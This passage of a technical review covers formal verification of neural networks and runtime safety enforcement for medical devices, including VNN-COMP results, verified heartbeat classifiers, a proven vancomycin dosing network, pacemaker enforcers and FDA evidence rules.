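In the example, only h2 is uncertain, because h1 is active throughout the region. Each additional uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could mean about 10^15 cases. Good bounds let a verifier settle most cases early, but nobody knows a method that does so for every network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact robustness verification is NP-hard. A method that was fast for all networks would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of search problems that have none known.

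*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems from the annual competition for verifiers in which networks encode logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that rules out that output also proves the puzzle unsolvable.

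Larger networks usually have more uncertain units and more layers in which slack can build up. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, measured the effect on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used two tools, ERAN and SafeDeep, to try to prove local robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in every pixel:

| Hidden layers | Proved by ERAN | Time per image | Proved by SafeDeep | Time per image |
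|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 units | 90.5% | 0.2 s | 91.5% | 0.8 s |
| 5 layers of 100 units | 75.5% | 1.7 s | 87% | 16 s |
| 8 layers of 200 units | 22.5% | 16 s | 73% | 240 s |

SafeDeep proved robustness for 73% of the same images on the largest network, so most of ERAN's failures there were due to loose bounds. Both tools approximate. Marabou gives exact answers, but even on the smallest network it left 954 of 1,800 questions unanswered with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

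Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. Some of the competition's problems come from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more uncertain units. Both versions satisfy the same properties, but proving them is harder for the rewritten one.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

In July 2026, 13 tools took part in the main track of VNN-COMP, which had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It runs on a graphics processor and combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a question into smaller ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that calculates similar bounds but never splits, produced 544 proofs. The difference gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. The competition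 has grown quickly. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), compared with 24 benchmarks in 2026.

The 94% somewhat overstates what verifiers can do, because the participants vote on which benchmarks count and some proposers simplify their networks to make verification feasible. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from a harder collection of six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Widening one of these networks raised its timeouts from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. Widening another, trained to tolerate larger changes in the image, made almost no difference.

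Network size is probably not the main obstacle to verifying a network in an implant. The network that won the 2022 heart-rhythm contest has fewer than 3,000 weights. The largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million, although some of the properties checked on it allow only a single pixel to vary. None of VNN-COMP's 24 main benchmarks uses heart signals.

Verifiers have bugs too. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, in second place, has no wrong answers on record, even though its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from its answers, not from a proof that the program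 is correct.

It would be more reliable for verifiers to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Researchers can also prove the verifier itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a program that certifies robustness.

Another problem is that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a processor rounds its results, which can push an output across a nearby limit. For an implant, engineers would need to include the rounding error in the bounds, much as the Pennsylvania group added the circuit board's input delay to its UPPAAL model and checked the properties again.

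### Verified heartbeat classifiers

Baninajjar and colleagues also verified networks that classify heartbeats. They used the MIT-BIH database, a public collection of ECGs, to train a separate network for each of 14 patients. Each network takes 320 voltage readings, a little under a second of signal, and labels the beat as normal or abnormal. The property was again local robustness, this time to small changes in every reading.

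Their main idea was to change the network to make it easier to verify. A program goes through the trained network one layer at a time, setting as many weights as possible to zero without changing how the network labels the beats in a validation set. With fewer weights, less slack builds up. Average accuracy barely changed (91.5% before and 92.0% after), while the number of beats with proven robustness rose by a factor of up to 34. At the setting with the 34-fold rise, the original networks must have been proven robust for fewer than 3% of beats.

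These proofs cover very little of what a patient needs. Each one applies only to small changes to one recorded beat, and a patient's test set had about 120 beats on average, which is less than two minutes of recording. The patient's next beat will often lie outside all of the proven regions. The networks also mislabelled about 8% of beats, or more than five a minute at a heart rate of 70 beats per minute. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) found a similar gap in networks that interpret brain signals, which can pass certification and still fail at their task.

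A classifier can also be designed to be robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of network whose outputs can't change faster than its inputs. If a whole network has this property, changing every reading by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so the label can't change when the highest score leads the second highest by more than 2ε. Checking that lead takes one subtraction instead of a search, but it still establishes only local robustness.

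A different property is more useful when engineers shrink a network to fit into an implant. In *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) prove that one network is right whenever another is, for every input in a region. They bound the difference between the two networks' margins. A margin is the correct label's score minus the other label's. Bounding each network separately would ignore that both receive the same input, just as interval arithmetic ignored that h1 and h2 share x1. For one set of digit networks, bounding them jointly narrowed the range of possible differences by 98.7%.

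Engineers would want to know that the small network is right whenever the original is. For heartbeat networks with rounded or deleted weights, Baninajjar and colleagues could prove this less often than the reverse, that the original is right whenever the small network is. Small networks trained to imitate the original did better. The comparison doesn't show that either network is right, but it could also help with retraining, because engineers could look for regions where the new network is provably at least as good as the old one.

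### From one output to every later moment

Some tools analyse a network together with its environment by calculating which states the system could reach after one step, then two, and so on. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that these proofs rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps because the approximation errors accumulate. If each step were one heartbeat, 300 steps would cover about five minutes.

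Daggitt and colleagues get a proof without a time limit by splitting it into two parts. They write the system as W(S(N)), a network N inside ordinary software S inside a world W. To prove that the system satisfies a safety property Φ, they look for a simpler property ψ of the network alone, such that:

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural network verifier proves ψ(N), which means that the trained network N satisfies the property ψ. A theorem prover proves that any function f satisfying ψ keeps the whole system safe. This second proof doesn't involve the network's weights.

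Their simplest example is a car in a crosswind, on a road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre line. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. If s1 is the latest reading and s0 the one before it, a car that keeps moving the same way will next be at about 2·s1 − s0. The network's steering correction u has to cancel most of this. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, ψ requires:

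|u + 2·s1 − s0| < 1.25

The sensor errors can add up to 0.75 to the car's next position, because the latest reading counts twice, and the wind can add up to 1. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre, so it is still on the road. Its next reading is within 3.25, and the same argument applies to the following step. The group completed this proof in four theorem provers.

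The two parts must use the same ψ. Engineers write it once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into questions for the verifier and an assumption for the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier work of this kind, in which the researchers joined the two parts on paper.

### A dosing network that stays below the limit

The medical example is vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 31.7% for patients with such damage in clinical practice. Daggitt and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Vancomycert*, present the same case.

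The network calculates the next dose from the drug concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Sirman and colleagues trained it on data from 50 patients simulated over 24 days, with a hand-written rule choosing a dose every 12 hours. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they only wanted to show that a network could satisfy the safety property. Komp's objection to training a pacemaker on a verified automaton applies here too, since a hospital could use the dosing rule itself.

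The model of the patient treats the body as a single volume V. After an oral dose D, the concentration at time t is:

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

Here ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, and ke is the rate at which the body removes it. The concentration rises, peaks at time t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke), and then falls. At the peak, the formula simplifies to D/V · e^(−ke·t*). The peak is therefore proportional to the dose, and a dose D raises the concentration by at most k·D, where k is the constant e^(−ke·t*)/V.

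This makes ψ simple. If c is the current concentration, L the limit and f(c) the dose that the network selects, then:

c + k·f(c) ≤ L

For example, if the limit is 20 mg per litre and the current concentration is 14, the next dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The exponentials are constants for a given patient, so the network's input and output appear only in a linear inequality, which Marabou can handle. Marabou checked this inequality for every concentration from zero to the limit, combined with temperatures of 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. This is the same kind of bounding problem as the one with x1 and x2, but with 192 hidden units instead of two.

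The rest of the proof, written in the theorem prover Rocq, is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that the time between doses is at least t*, so when the device gives a new dose, all the earlier ones have passed their peaks and their combined concentration can only fall. The new dose adds at most k·f(c), so by ψ the total stays at or below L until the next dose. The same argument applies to each later dose, so the limit holds after any number of doses. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long, and Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first of its kind for a continuous system in a general-purpose theorem prover.

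Rocq doesn't check Marabou's result but accepts it as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the conclusion. The tools also affected the property itself. Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues made the network's output always slightly positive. But at exactly the limit, the only safe dose is zero. They therefore required a tiny dose when the concentration is within 1% of the limit and treated any dose that small as zero, as a real device would also have to do.

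### What the proof assumes about the patient

The theorem does not guarantee that the network gives enough of the drug. A network that never gives the drug satisfies ψ, much as a pacemaker that never paces satisfies the upper rate requirement.

The formula also poorly matches how hospitals use vancomycin. For severe infections, they give it intravenously because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues chose the single-volume model because it is easy to verify, and they acknowledge that more accurate models with several compartments exist. In those models, the drug spreads from the blood into other tissue over time, so its concentration in the blood can peak higher than a single-volume model predicts.

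Another gap is in the theorem's definition of total concentration, which adds up only the doses that the device gives. If a patient starts with some of the drug already in their blood, that drug affects the size of the first dose but isn't included in the total, so the theorem doesn't bound the full concentration. The repair looks easy if the earlier drug is already declining, since engineers could add a term for it and the same argument should work.

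Both papers describe the total as an overestimate because the body removes the drug faster when more is present. In this model each dose's curve already includes that effect, so the total is exact and adds no safety margin. The proof has some margin because it treats the drug level from earlier doses as constant while the level from the new dose is still rising.

A patient who responds well to treatment could also leave the range that Marabou checked, because a healthy white cell count is often below 7,500. The proof doesn't restrict the dose outside that range. It also treats the concentration reading as exact, although engineers could allow for sensor error as the car example does.

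The most worrying assumption is that ke stays fixed, because vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which remove it from the blood. Suppose ka is 1 per hour, ke is 0.2 per hour, and the model predicts that a first dose will peak at the limit of 20 mg per litre. If the patient's kidneys work half as well as the model assumes, the dose will peak at about 23. High concentrations could then damage the kidneys further and slow the removal of later doses. A model with a fixed ke can't reproduce this feedback loop.

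Engineers could make the proof cover every value of ke by requiring c + f(c)/V ≤ L, as long as earlier doses still peak before the next one. This works because a dose D can't raise the concentration by more than D/V, however slowly the body removes the drug. The requirement would permit only smaller doses, reducing the largest first dose by a third with the rates in this example.

### The same proof structure in a pacemaker

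The vancomycin proof has the same form as H ∥ P ⊨ φ, with a patient model in place of the heart. Its induction also works like the invariant for the lower rate rule, which holds at one ventricular event and still holds at the next. The main differences are in how general the environment is and in what engineers have to repeat after a change:

| | Pacemaker in UPPAAL | Vancomycin dosing |
|---|---|---|
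| Environment | random heart, which may beat at any moment | one concentration curve per dose |
| Controller | five hand-written timers | any function that satisfies ψ, then one trained network |
| Requirement | at most 1,000 ms between ventricular events | concentration never above the limit |
| How the proof covers all time | search of all groups of clock values | induction on the number of doses |
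| After a change of settings | repeat the search | repeat the Marabou check |
| After a change to the controller | repeat the search | repeat the Marabou check |

The last row shows an advantage for a device with a network. The Rocq proof holds for any function that satisfies ψ, so engineers only have to run Marabou again after retraining. The Rocq proof also covers all positive values of ka and ke, provided they differ, but Marabou checks one set of values at a time, so every patient with different values needs a new run. Unlike UPPAAL, this approach requires somebody to first find an intermediate property ψ that is simple enough for a verifier to check and strong enough to prove the theorem.

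A similar proof could be made for a pacing network if its inputs were timer readings. For the lower rate, ψ would require the network to score "pace" higher than "wait" whenever 1,000 ms have passed since the last ventricular event, whatever the other inputs are. A verifier could check this for the network, and a theorem prover could show that any controller with this property meets the lower rate requirement with the random heart. The result would be better supported than the vancomycin theorem because the random heart allows every sequence of beats. The approach fails for a network that reads voltages, because ψ would then need a formula that defines which traces contain a heartbeat.

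Where a suitable ψ exists, engineers could satisfy it without verifying the network. In the vancomycin device, a line of ordinary code could reduce any dose above (L − c)/k to that amount. ψ would then hold for any network, and safety would depend on that line, the concentration reading and the patient model.

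## Enforcing safety rules while the device runs

The line of code that caps the vancomycin dose is a small runtime enforcer, a program that checks a device's signals while the device runs and changes those that would break a stated rule. In 2017 Pinisetty and colleagues designed one for pacemakers. It sits between the heart and the pacemaker, so every sensed beat and every pacing pulse passes through it, and it can change either. It leaves rate adaptation and signal processing to the pacemaker and intervenes only to protect a few "life or death" properties.

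An enforcer needs no heart model because it only has to handle the beats that actually occur. The group sees this as an advantage over a proof about a heart that keeps changing.

### Five rules, one tick at a time

The rules come from the pacemaker model by Jiang's group. One rule uses the atrial escape interval (AEI), the longest the pacemaker waits for an atrial event after a ventricular one. With an LRI of 1,000 ms and an AVI of 150 ms, the AEI is 850 ms.

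| Rule | Requirement | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | AP and VP never happen at the same moment | withhold a pulse |
| P2 | a VS or VP follows every atrial event within the AVI | add a VP |
| P3 | an AS or AP follows every ventricular event within the AEI | add an AP |
| P4 | the next ventricular event comes only after the URI | withhold a VP or delete a VS |
| P5 | the next ventricular event comes within the LRI | add a VP |

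Each rule is an automaton whose clocks count ticks of 1 ms. In every tick, the enforcer goes through the same steps:

1. It reads AS and VS from the heart.
2. It checks whether the rules can still hold after this input. If not, it replaces the input with one that keeps this possible.
3. It runs the pacemaker's program for one tick on the resulting input.
4. It reads AP and VP from the pacemaker, and checks and replaces them in the same way.
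5. It releases the signals and updates its automaton.

If several replacements would work, the published algorithm picks one at random.

If a pacemaker stops pacing after a sensed atrial beat, as Medtronic's recalled devices did, the enforcer adds a VP when the AVI runs out with no ventricular event. This could have helped patients with those devices if the enforcer's own circuit was still working and had received the atrial beat.

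Older enforcers can stop a program or delay a signal until it is safe to release. A pacemaker's enforcer can't do either, because the heart can't be paused. Pinisetty and colleagues therefore require the enforcer to respond within the same tick. It also can't take back a signal it has released, and it must leave signals unchanged if the rules can hold without a change.

They prove that such an enforcer exists exactly when every situation that can arise without a violation has at least one continuation that leads to an acceptable state. A rule that permits any first event but no second event does not meet this condition, because the enforcer has no permitted event to release in the second tick. The condition is easier to satisfy because the enforcer can choose both the sensed beats and the pulses in the continuation.

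Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues explain in *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers* why two separate one-way enforcers would not be enough. P2, for example, accepts either a VS from the heart or a VP from the device, so an enforcer that monitors only one direction can't determine whether the rule holds. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) argues that an enforcer that needs access to all the relevant signals doesn't scale naturally to networks of controllers. This limitation matters more in a factory than in a pacemaker with four signals.

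### What the software version costs

The group ran the heart model, pacemaker and enforcer together on an 800 MHz processor for 100 seconds of simulated time. With a detailed heart model, enforcing one rule increased the running time by 0.67% to 1.42%, and enforcing rules P2 and P3 together increased it by 4.61%. With the much simpler random heart model, the increases were 6.59% to 10.14% for one rule and 25.02% for P2 and P3 together.

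These percentages include the time spent simulating a heart, which a real device doesn't do, so the absolute times are more useful. Enforcing one rule took less than a microsecond per tick, and enforcing both took at most 2.4 microseconds, out of the 1,000 available. But a pacemaker's processor is much slower. If enforcing both rules took the same number of clock cycles on the 4 MHz processor that the Pennsylvania group tested, it would take about 500 microseconds. That group's pacemaker code already needed up to 738 microseconds at that speed, so the code and the enforcement would not fit into one tick together, though they would at 8 MHz.

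Counting whole ticks also shifts each time limit slightly. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that the error stays below one tick, which is well within the 5 ms tolerance they give for pacemaker intervals.

### When two rules conflict

With an AVI of 150 ms and a URI of 400 ms, P2 and P4 can contradict each other. If a ventricular event occurs at 0 ms and the atrium beats at 200 ms, P2 requires a ventricular event by 350 ms, but P4 forbids one before 400 ms. An ordinary pacemaker correctly paces at 400 ms, which breaks P2 by 50 ms.

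Pinisetty and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. The only rules they combined were P2 and P3, which never conflict because one calls for a ventricular event and the other for an atrial event. They left priorities between rules to future work. Still, their definitions determine what an enforcer for P2 and P4 would have to do, and the answer depends on details that look harmless:

| Reading of the rules | Result |
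|---|---|
| P4 covers natural beats and pulses, and a run is unacceptable while P2 still awaits a ventricular event | the enforcer deletes the atrial beat at 200 ms |
| P4 covers natural beats and pulses, and a run stays acceptable until P2's deadline has passed | no enforcer exists |
| P4 covers only pulses | the enforcer adds a false VS at 350 ms |

The first reading follows the group's worked example of a similar rule. Once the atrium has beaten at 200 ms, no later sequence of events can satisfy both rules, so the enforcer removes the beat as soon as it arrives. It would also remove every other atrial beat in the first 250 ms, so the two rules together create a refractory period that nobody specified. If no other atrial beat follows, the pacemaker paces the atrium at 850 ms and the ventricle at 1,000 ms, instead of pacing the ventricle at 400 ms.

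Under the second reading, the enforcer must let the atrial beat through. This leaves it no permitted signal at 350 ms, so the two rules together fail the enforceability test.

Both readings have another problem. P4 is meant to prevent pacing too early, but because it also applies to natural beats, it can cause a pulse that comes too early. Suppose the atrium beats at 260 ms and the ventricle beats early, naturally, at 300 ms. The enforcer deletes the VS because it came before 400 ms. The pacemaker therefore paces when the AVI ends at 410 ms, only 110 ms after a real beat, while the ventricles may still be recovering.

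In an example in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Roop (2021) words P4 to restrict only pulses, as Jiang's group does in its upper rate property. Natural beats then pass through unchanged, but P4 still conflicts with P2. At 350 ms, P2 requires a VS or a VP and P4 forbids a VP, so only a VS satisfies both. If the heart hasn't produced one, the published algorithm has to output a false VS.

The pacemaker receives this VS, cancels the pulse it would have delivered at 400 ms and restarts its timers. If the atrium keeps beating every 350 ms, the same thing happens in every cycle. In a patient whose AV node blocks every signal and whose ventricles don't beat by themselves, the heart would pump no blood, even though the signals the enforcer releases would satisfy all five rules indefinitely.

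This follows from the published definitions, but nobody has reported it in an actual enforcer. It is easy to prevent by adding an exception to P2 that lets the ventricular event come at the end of the AVI or the URI, whichever is later. Sharma's formula for the AV delay needed the same exception. With this exception, and with P4 limited to pulses, an enforcer could satisfy all five rules by adding or withholding pulses, without ever changing a sensed beat.

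### Correcting a signal without correcting the heart

Changing inputs makes sense in another of the group's examples. If a driver presses the brake while cruise control is on, an enforcer can let the brake signal through and drop the cruise signal. Both signals are commands, so dropping one determines what the car does. A VS, however, is a measurement, so adding or deleting one can make the record obey the rule but doesn't change whether the heart beat.

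The group wants to change measurements mainly for security, since an attacker might feed false readings to a controller. Correcting those readings could bring the record closer to the truth. But the rules alone can't distinguish a false beat from a real one that comes at an unusual time, and pacemaker patients are likely to have unusual beats.

Shields, an earlier kind of enforcer, monitor both the controller's inputs and its outputs but change only the outputs. This seems the better design for a pacemaker, because a shield can enforce the rules only by adding or withholding real pulses, not by altering the inputs.

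### Moving the enforcer into hardware

Pearce, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware*, built the enforcer as a circuit tailored to an individual patient. Roop, who worked on both the software and hardware versions, explains the move to hardware by calling enforcers "omnipotent", because they can change any signal. A faulty or hacked enforcer could therefore be catastrophic. Software can be altered, and it can stop if another part of the program hangs. A fixed circuit avoids both problems and is easier to analyse by itself.

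The group checked the circuit with EBMC, a model checker for hardware designs. EBMC confirmed that no combination of signals can take the circuit from a state that isn't a violation to one that is in a single step. Checking single steps is enough, by the same kind of induction as in the vancomycin proof. Most versions took less than a tenth of a second to check. An automatic combination of all five rules, with 17 states and 304 transitions, took 12.6 seconds.

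This proof covers only the enforcer's record, so a circuit that deletes atrial beats or adds ventricular beats that did not occur to avoid a violation would pass the same check.

The circuit's delay was at most 206 nanoseconds in the versions with a reported figure, or 20 microseconds at the slow clock speed assumed for the power estimate, and both are negligible for a pacemaker. Power is a bigger concern. Design software estimated that the circuit would use 0.03 to 0.08 milliwatts on a programmable chip, not counting the chip's idle power. Roop gives no figure for the 17-state version, but a more compact version of the five rules used 0.07 milliwatts.

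The overhead of 0.07 milliwatts adds up to about 6 watt-hours over ten years, more than a pacemaker battery usually holds, although Pearce and colleagues call it minimal. A purpose-built chip would need much less power, so this is a reason to avoid the prototype's chip, not hardware enforcers in general.

Roop also points out that the whole system's failure rate becomes the enforcer's, because the enforcer takes over if the pacemaker fails, but a working pacemaker can't make up for a failed enforcer. This failure rate counts only failures that the rules cover. For example, P4 stops an attacker from pacing faster than the upper rate, but not from pacing at 150 beats per minute all night.

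Fixed hardware also makes it harder to adjust treatment. If a doctor lengthens the AVI from 150 to 250 ms to give the patient's own AV node time to work, an enforcer that still has the old value would pace at 150 ms in every cycle and undo the change. If the doctor can update the enforcer by radio, an attacker may be able to do so too.

### Guarding a controller nobody can read

The enforcer treats the pacemaker as a black box. It passes in two signals, gets two back, and checks them against the rules. Its correctness proof doesn't use the pacemaker's code, so it holds for five hand-written timers and for a neural network. The proof still holds after someone retrains the network, with no new check.

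*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, and a simpler program determines which of them the system may carry out. That program can correct single actions, as a shield does, or hand control to a simple verified controller, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture. Simplex depends on the backup being safe, and Safety Mode in the Accolade pacemakers showed that a simple fallback can be badly suited to some patients.

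Learned pacing policies, such as those trained at Bombay and Boulder, are natural candidates for a shield. But the 2017 algorithm doesn't notify the controller when the enforcer changes the controller's output. If the enforcer adds a pulse, the controller's timers keep running as if there had been none, unless the ventricular lead senses the resulting beat. A network that relies on its memory of recent events could then be in a situation that never occurred in training.

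Even with a perfect enforcer, much of the pacemaker's safety still depends on the controller. Endless loop tachycardia satisfies all five rules once P2 has its exception. The enforcer could even keep the loop going when the pacemaker lengthens its PVARP to break it, because the rules contain no refractory periods and the enforcer receives signals directly from the heart. It would treat a backward signal at 200 ms as an atrial event and add the ventricular pulse at 400 ms that the pacemaker had withheld.

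Mode switching has the same problem. P2 requires the ventricles to follow the atria, which a switch to VDI is meant to stop. An enforcer therefore has to account for the current mode and the reasons the device may depart from a rule. Each exception reduces the simplicity that was the reason to trust the enforcer. Pinisetty and colleagues planned to develop patient-specific rules with physicians, which seems essential before anyone gives an enforcer control over pulses.

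### Rules about continuous signals

The five rules concern events that either happen or don't. Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, extend enforcement to signals with continuous values, such as speed or voltage. Signal temporal logic states conditions on such values over time. One of their examples requires a car to stop at some moment between 5 and 10 seconds from now, with a speed of at most 30 until then:

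(v ≤ 30) U[5,10] (v = 0)

Their enforcer records when a condition such as v ≤ 30 becomes true or false, and when the time window starts and ends. An automaton determines which condition needs repair, and an optimisation step finds the smallest change to the signal that repairs it. In three vehicle examples with up to 20 violations, this took at most 0.34 ms.

The method can't yet express the basic pacemaker rules. It excludes formulas with one temporal operator inside another, and the lower rate formula, □(V → ◇≤LRI V), has ◇ inside □. The method's time windows start at the beginning of the signal, but a pacemaker needs a new window after every beat.

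The method also works by changing the signal. In the stopping example, the enforcer lowered four speed spikes to the limit. This slows the car if the signal is a command to the motor, but changes only the number if it is a speedometer reading. Even with a logic that can refer to voltages, the formula for which voltages show a dangerous rhythm is still missing.

### Checking a proof a few seconds ahead

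An enforcer reacts when a rule is about to be broken. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) looks further ahead by using a certificate, a function B that gives every state of a system a number. B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system must never move from a state where B is at least zero to one where B is negative. A certificate that meets these conditions proves that the system stays safe. For a car approaching a wall, B could be the remaining distance minus the braking distance.

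Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as B, and then have to verify that it meets these conditions everywhere. Verification time grows quickly with the size of the network. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight units and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. With eight layers of 16 units, it had produced no result after two hours.

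Henzinger and colleagues check only the states that the system could reach soon. At each step, their monitor calculates a region that is sure to contain the system's path over the next few seconds and tests the certificate there. The only information it needs about the controller is the limits on its commands. If the test fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

In simulations, a satellite approached another and received a new command every 100 ms. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. For a certificate that the conventional verifier had found invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. So an invalid certificate can still hold in the states a system visits, and a short look ahead may miss the states where it fails.

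Several of the method's requirements are hard to meet in a pacemaker. The satellite's monitor receives its position and velocity and has good equations for its motion. A pacemaker gets voltages from one or two leads, and the random heart model allows a beat at any moment, so any predictions would be very broad. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a fail-safe may act too late if the system is close to the edge of the safe region. Drug dosing is a better match, because the concentration changes slowly and follows an equation, although the equation has to fit the patient.

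### Who decides that a beat occurred

All of these methods rely on a description of the heart that another part of the device produces. Zheng and colleagues, writing mainly about vehicles and drones, argue that a monitor is only as valid as the process that turns physical signals into symbols. If a perception network leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a street, the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but wrong about the actual street. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment, but Safety Mode provides a real example of the same failure. When chest-muscle signals register as VS events, P5 holds, so an enforcer would not add a pulse.

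A learned sensing stage would make such errors harder to anticipate. If a network that converts the lead voltage into AS and VS events mistook noise for beats in one patient, a verified enforcer behind it would correctly apply the rules to beats that never happened. Putting the enforcer in front of the network wouldn't help, because the rules refer to events and the raw trace contains only voltages.

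Zheng and colleagues suggest that a perception component should pass on its uncertainty and be able to report "unknown". A car can often respond to that by slowing down, but a pacemaker has no equally safe response. If it paces when it is unsure whether the ventricle has just beaten, the pulse may arrive while the ventricles are recovering. If it waits, a patient with no rhythm of their own gets no heartbeat. Which risk is smaller depends on the patient, so a cardiologist would have to choose the response in advance.

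A second, independent sensor would help more than another rule. After the FDA recalled about 465,000 pacemakers that were vulnerable to hacking, *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues) proposed a wearable monitor that reads the ECG through the skin and never communicates with the pacemaker. The monitor checks versions of the same five rules against the ECG waves. If muscle noise on the lead made the pacemaker withhold pulses, the ventricular waves would be missing from the ECG and the monitor could raise an alarm, unless the noise also misled the monitor's signal processing.

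The group tested the wearable device's software on a recording from a 63-year-old man with a pacemaker and complete heart block, but didn't build the device itself. Such a monitor also can't pace the heart, so its alarm would help only if someone could respond in time, and a person whose heart stops beating loses consciousness within seconds.

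## What regulators ask for as evidence

A verified enforcer can help patients only if a regulator approves the pacemaker that contains it. The US regulator, the FDA, doesn't require a formal proof for any part of a pacemaker. A company may submit one, but it still needs tests and evidence from patients.

### What the maker of a pacemaker has to show

Implantable pacemakers are in Class III, the highest of the FDA's three risk classes, so a company needs premarket approval (PMA) before it can sell a new one. To get approval, the company has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Federal rules list the evidence that counts, mainly clinical studies, well-documented case histories and experience with devices already on the market. A theorem about a pacemaker's timers can add to this evidence but can't replace it, because it doesn't show that patients faint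 less often.

The application also covers laboratory tests, manufacturing and software. For the software, companies usually follow two international standards. One of them, IEC 62304, sets out the steps of development. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), a paper about artificial organs by Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), summarises these steps. The company first classifies the software by the harm its failure could cause. It then tests each unit of code, combines the units, often causes faults on purpose to see whether the safety measures respond, and runs the combined software on the real hardware. At release, it lists every known defect left in the software and justifies each one in writing.

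ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires the company to list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risks and decide whether what remains is acceptable. Of the two mode-switch faults that UPPAAL found, a company could probably leave in the one that delays a single beat by 150 ms and put it on the list of known defects. It would probably have a hard time justifying the other, which lets a fast atrium drive the ventricles at 150 beats per minute for hours.

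### Allowed, but not required

FDA guidance from 2002 describes testing as one of several ways to verify software, alongside code inspection and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Model checking fits easily into that list. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, also lets companies use approaches other than the recommended ones, provided they meet legal requirements. The agency encourages companies to talk to it early if they plan to validate a device with novel methods.

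It is harder to tell whether the FDA would accept a proof in place of some of the tests, because the agency publishes a summary of the evidence behind each PMA but keeps most of the application confidential. Nobody appears to have reported a pacemaker approval that relied on a formal proof, but so little is public that this is weak evidence that none exists.

The agency does know the methods, since its engineers worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a formal reference model of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a patient's vein. A nuclear regulator has gone further. Malhotra and colleagues describe the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario as one of the earliest cases in which a national regulator accepted mathematical proof instead of relying on testing alone. They cite a history by Mark Lawford and Alan Wassyng, who both worked on the Pacemaker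 Challenge.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured safety argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this pacemaker maintains the lower rate", into smaller claims that can each be supported with evidence. For a verified pacemaker, the smaller claims would be that the formula expresses the requirement, that the model satisfies the formula, that the heart model allows every rhythm that matters, and that the device behaves like its model. A UPPAAL proof supports only the claim that the model satisfies the formula. Writing down the other claims lets a reviewer see which depend on tests or on judgment.

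The University of Pennsylvania team started its assurance case by tracing each element of its model, such as a transition between two states, to a paragraph in Boston Scientific's document that justifies it. This check finds behaviour in the model that the document doesn't call for. Finding requirements that the model omits takes the opposite check, from each paragraph to the model.

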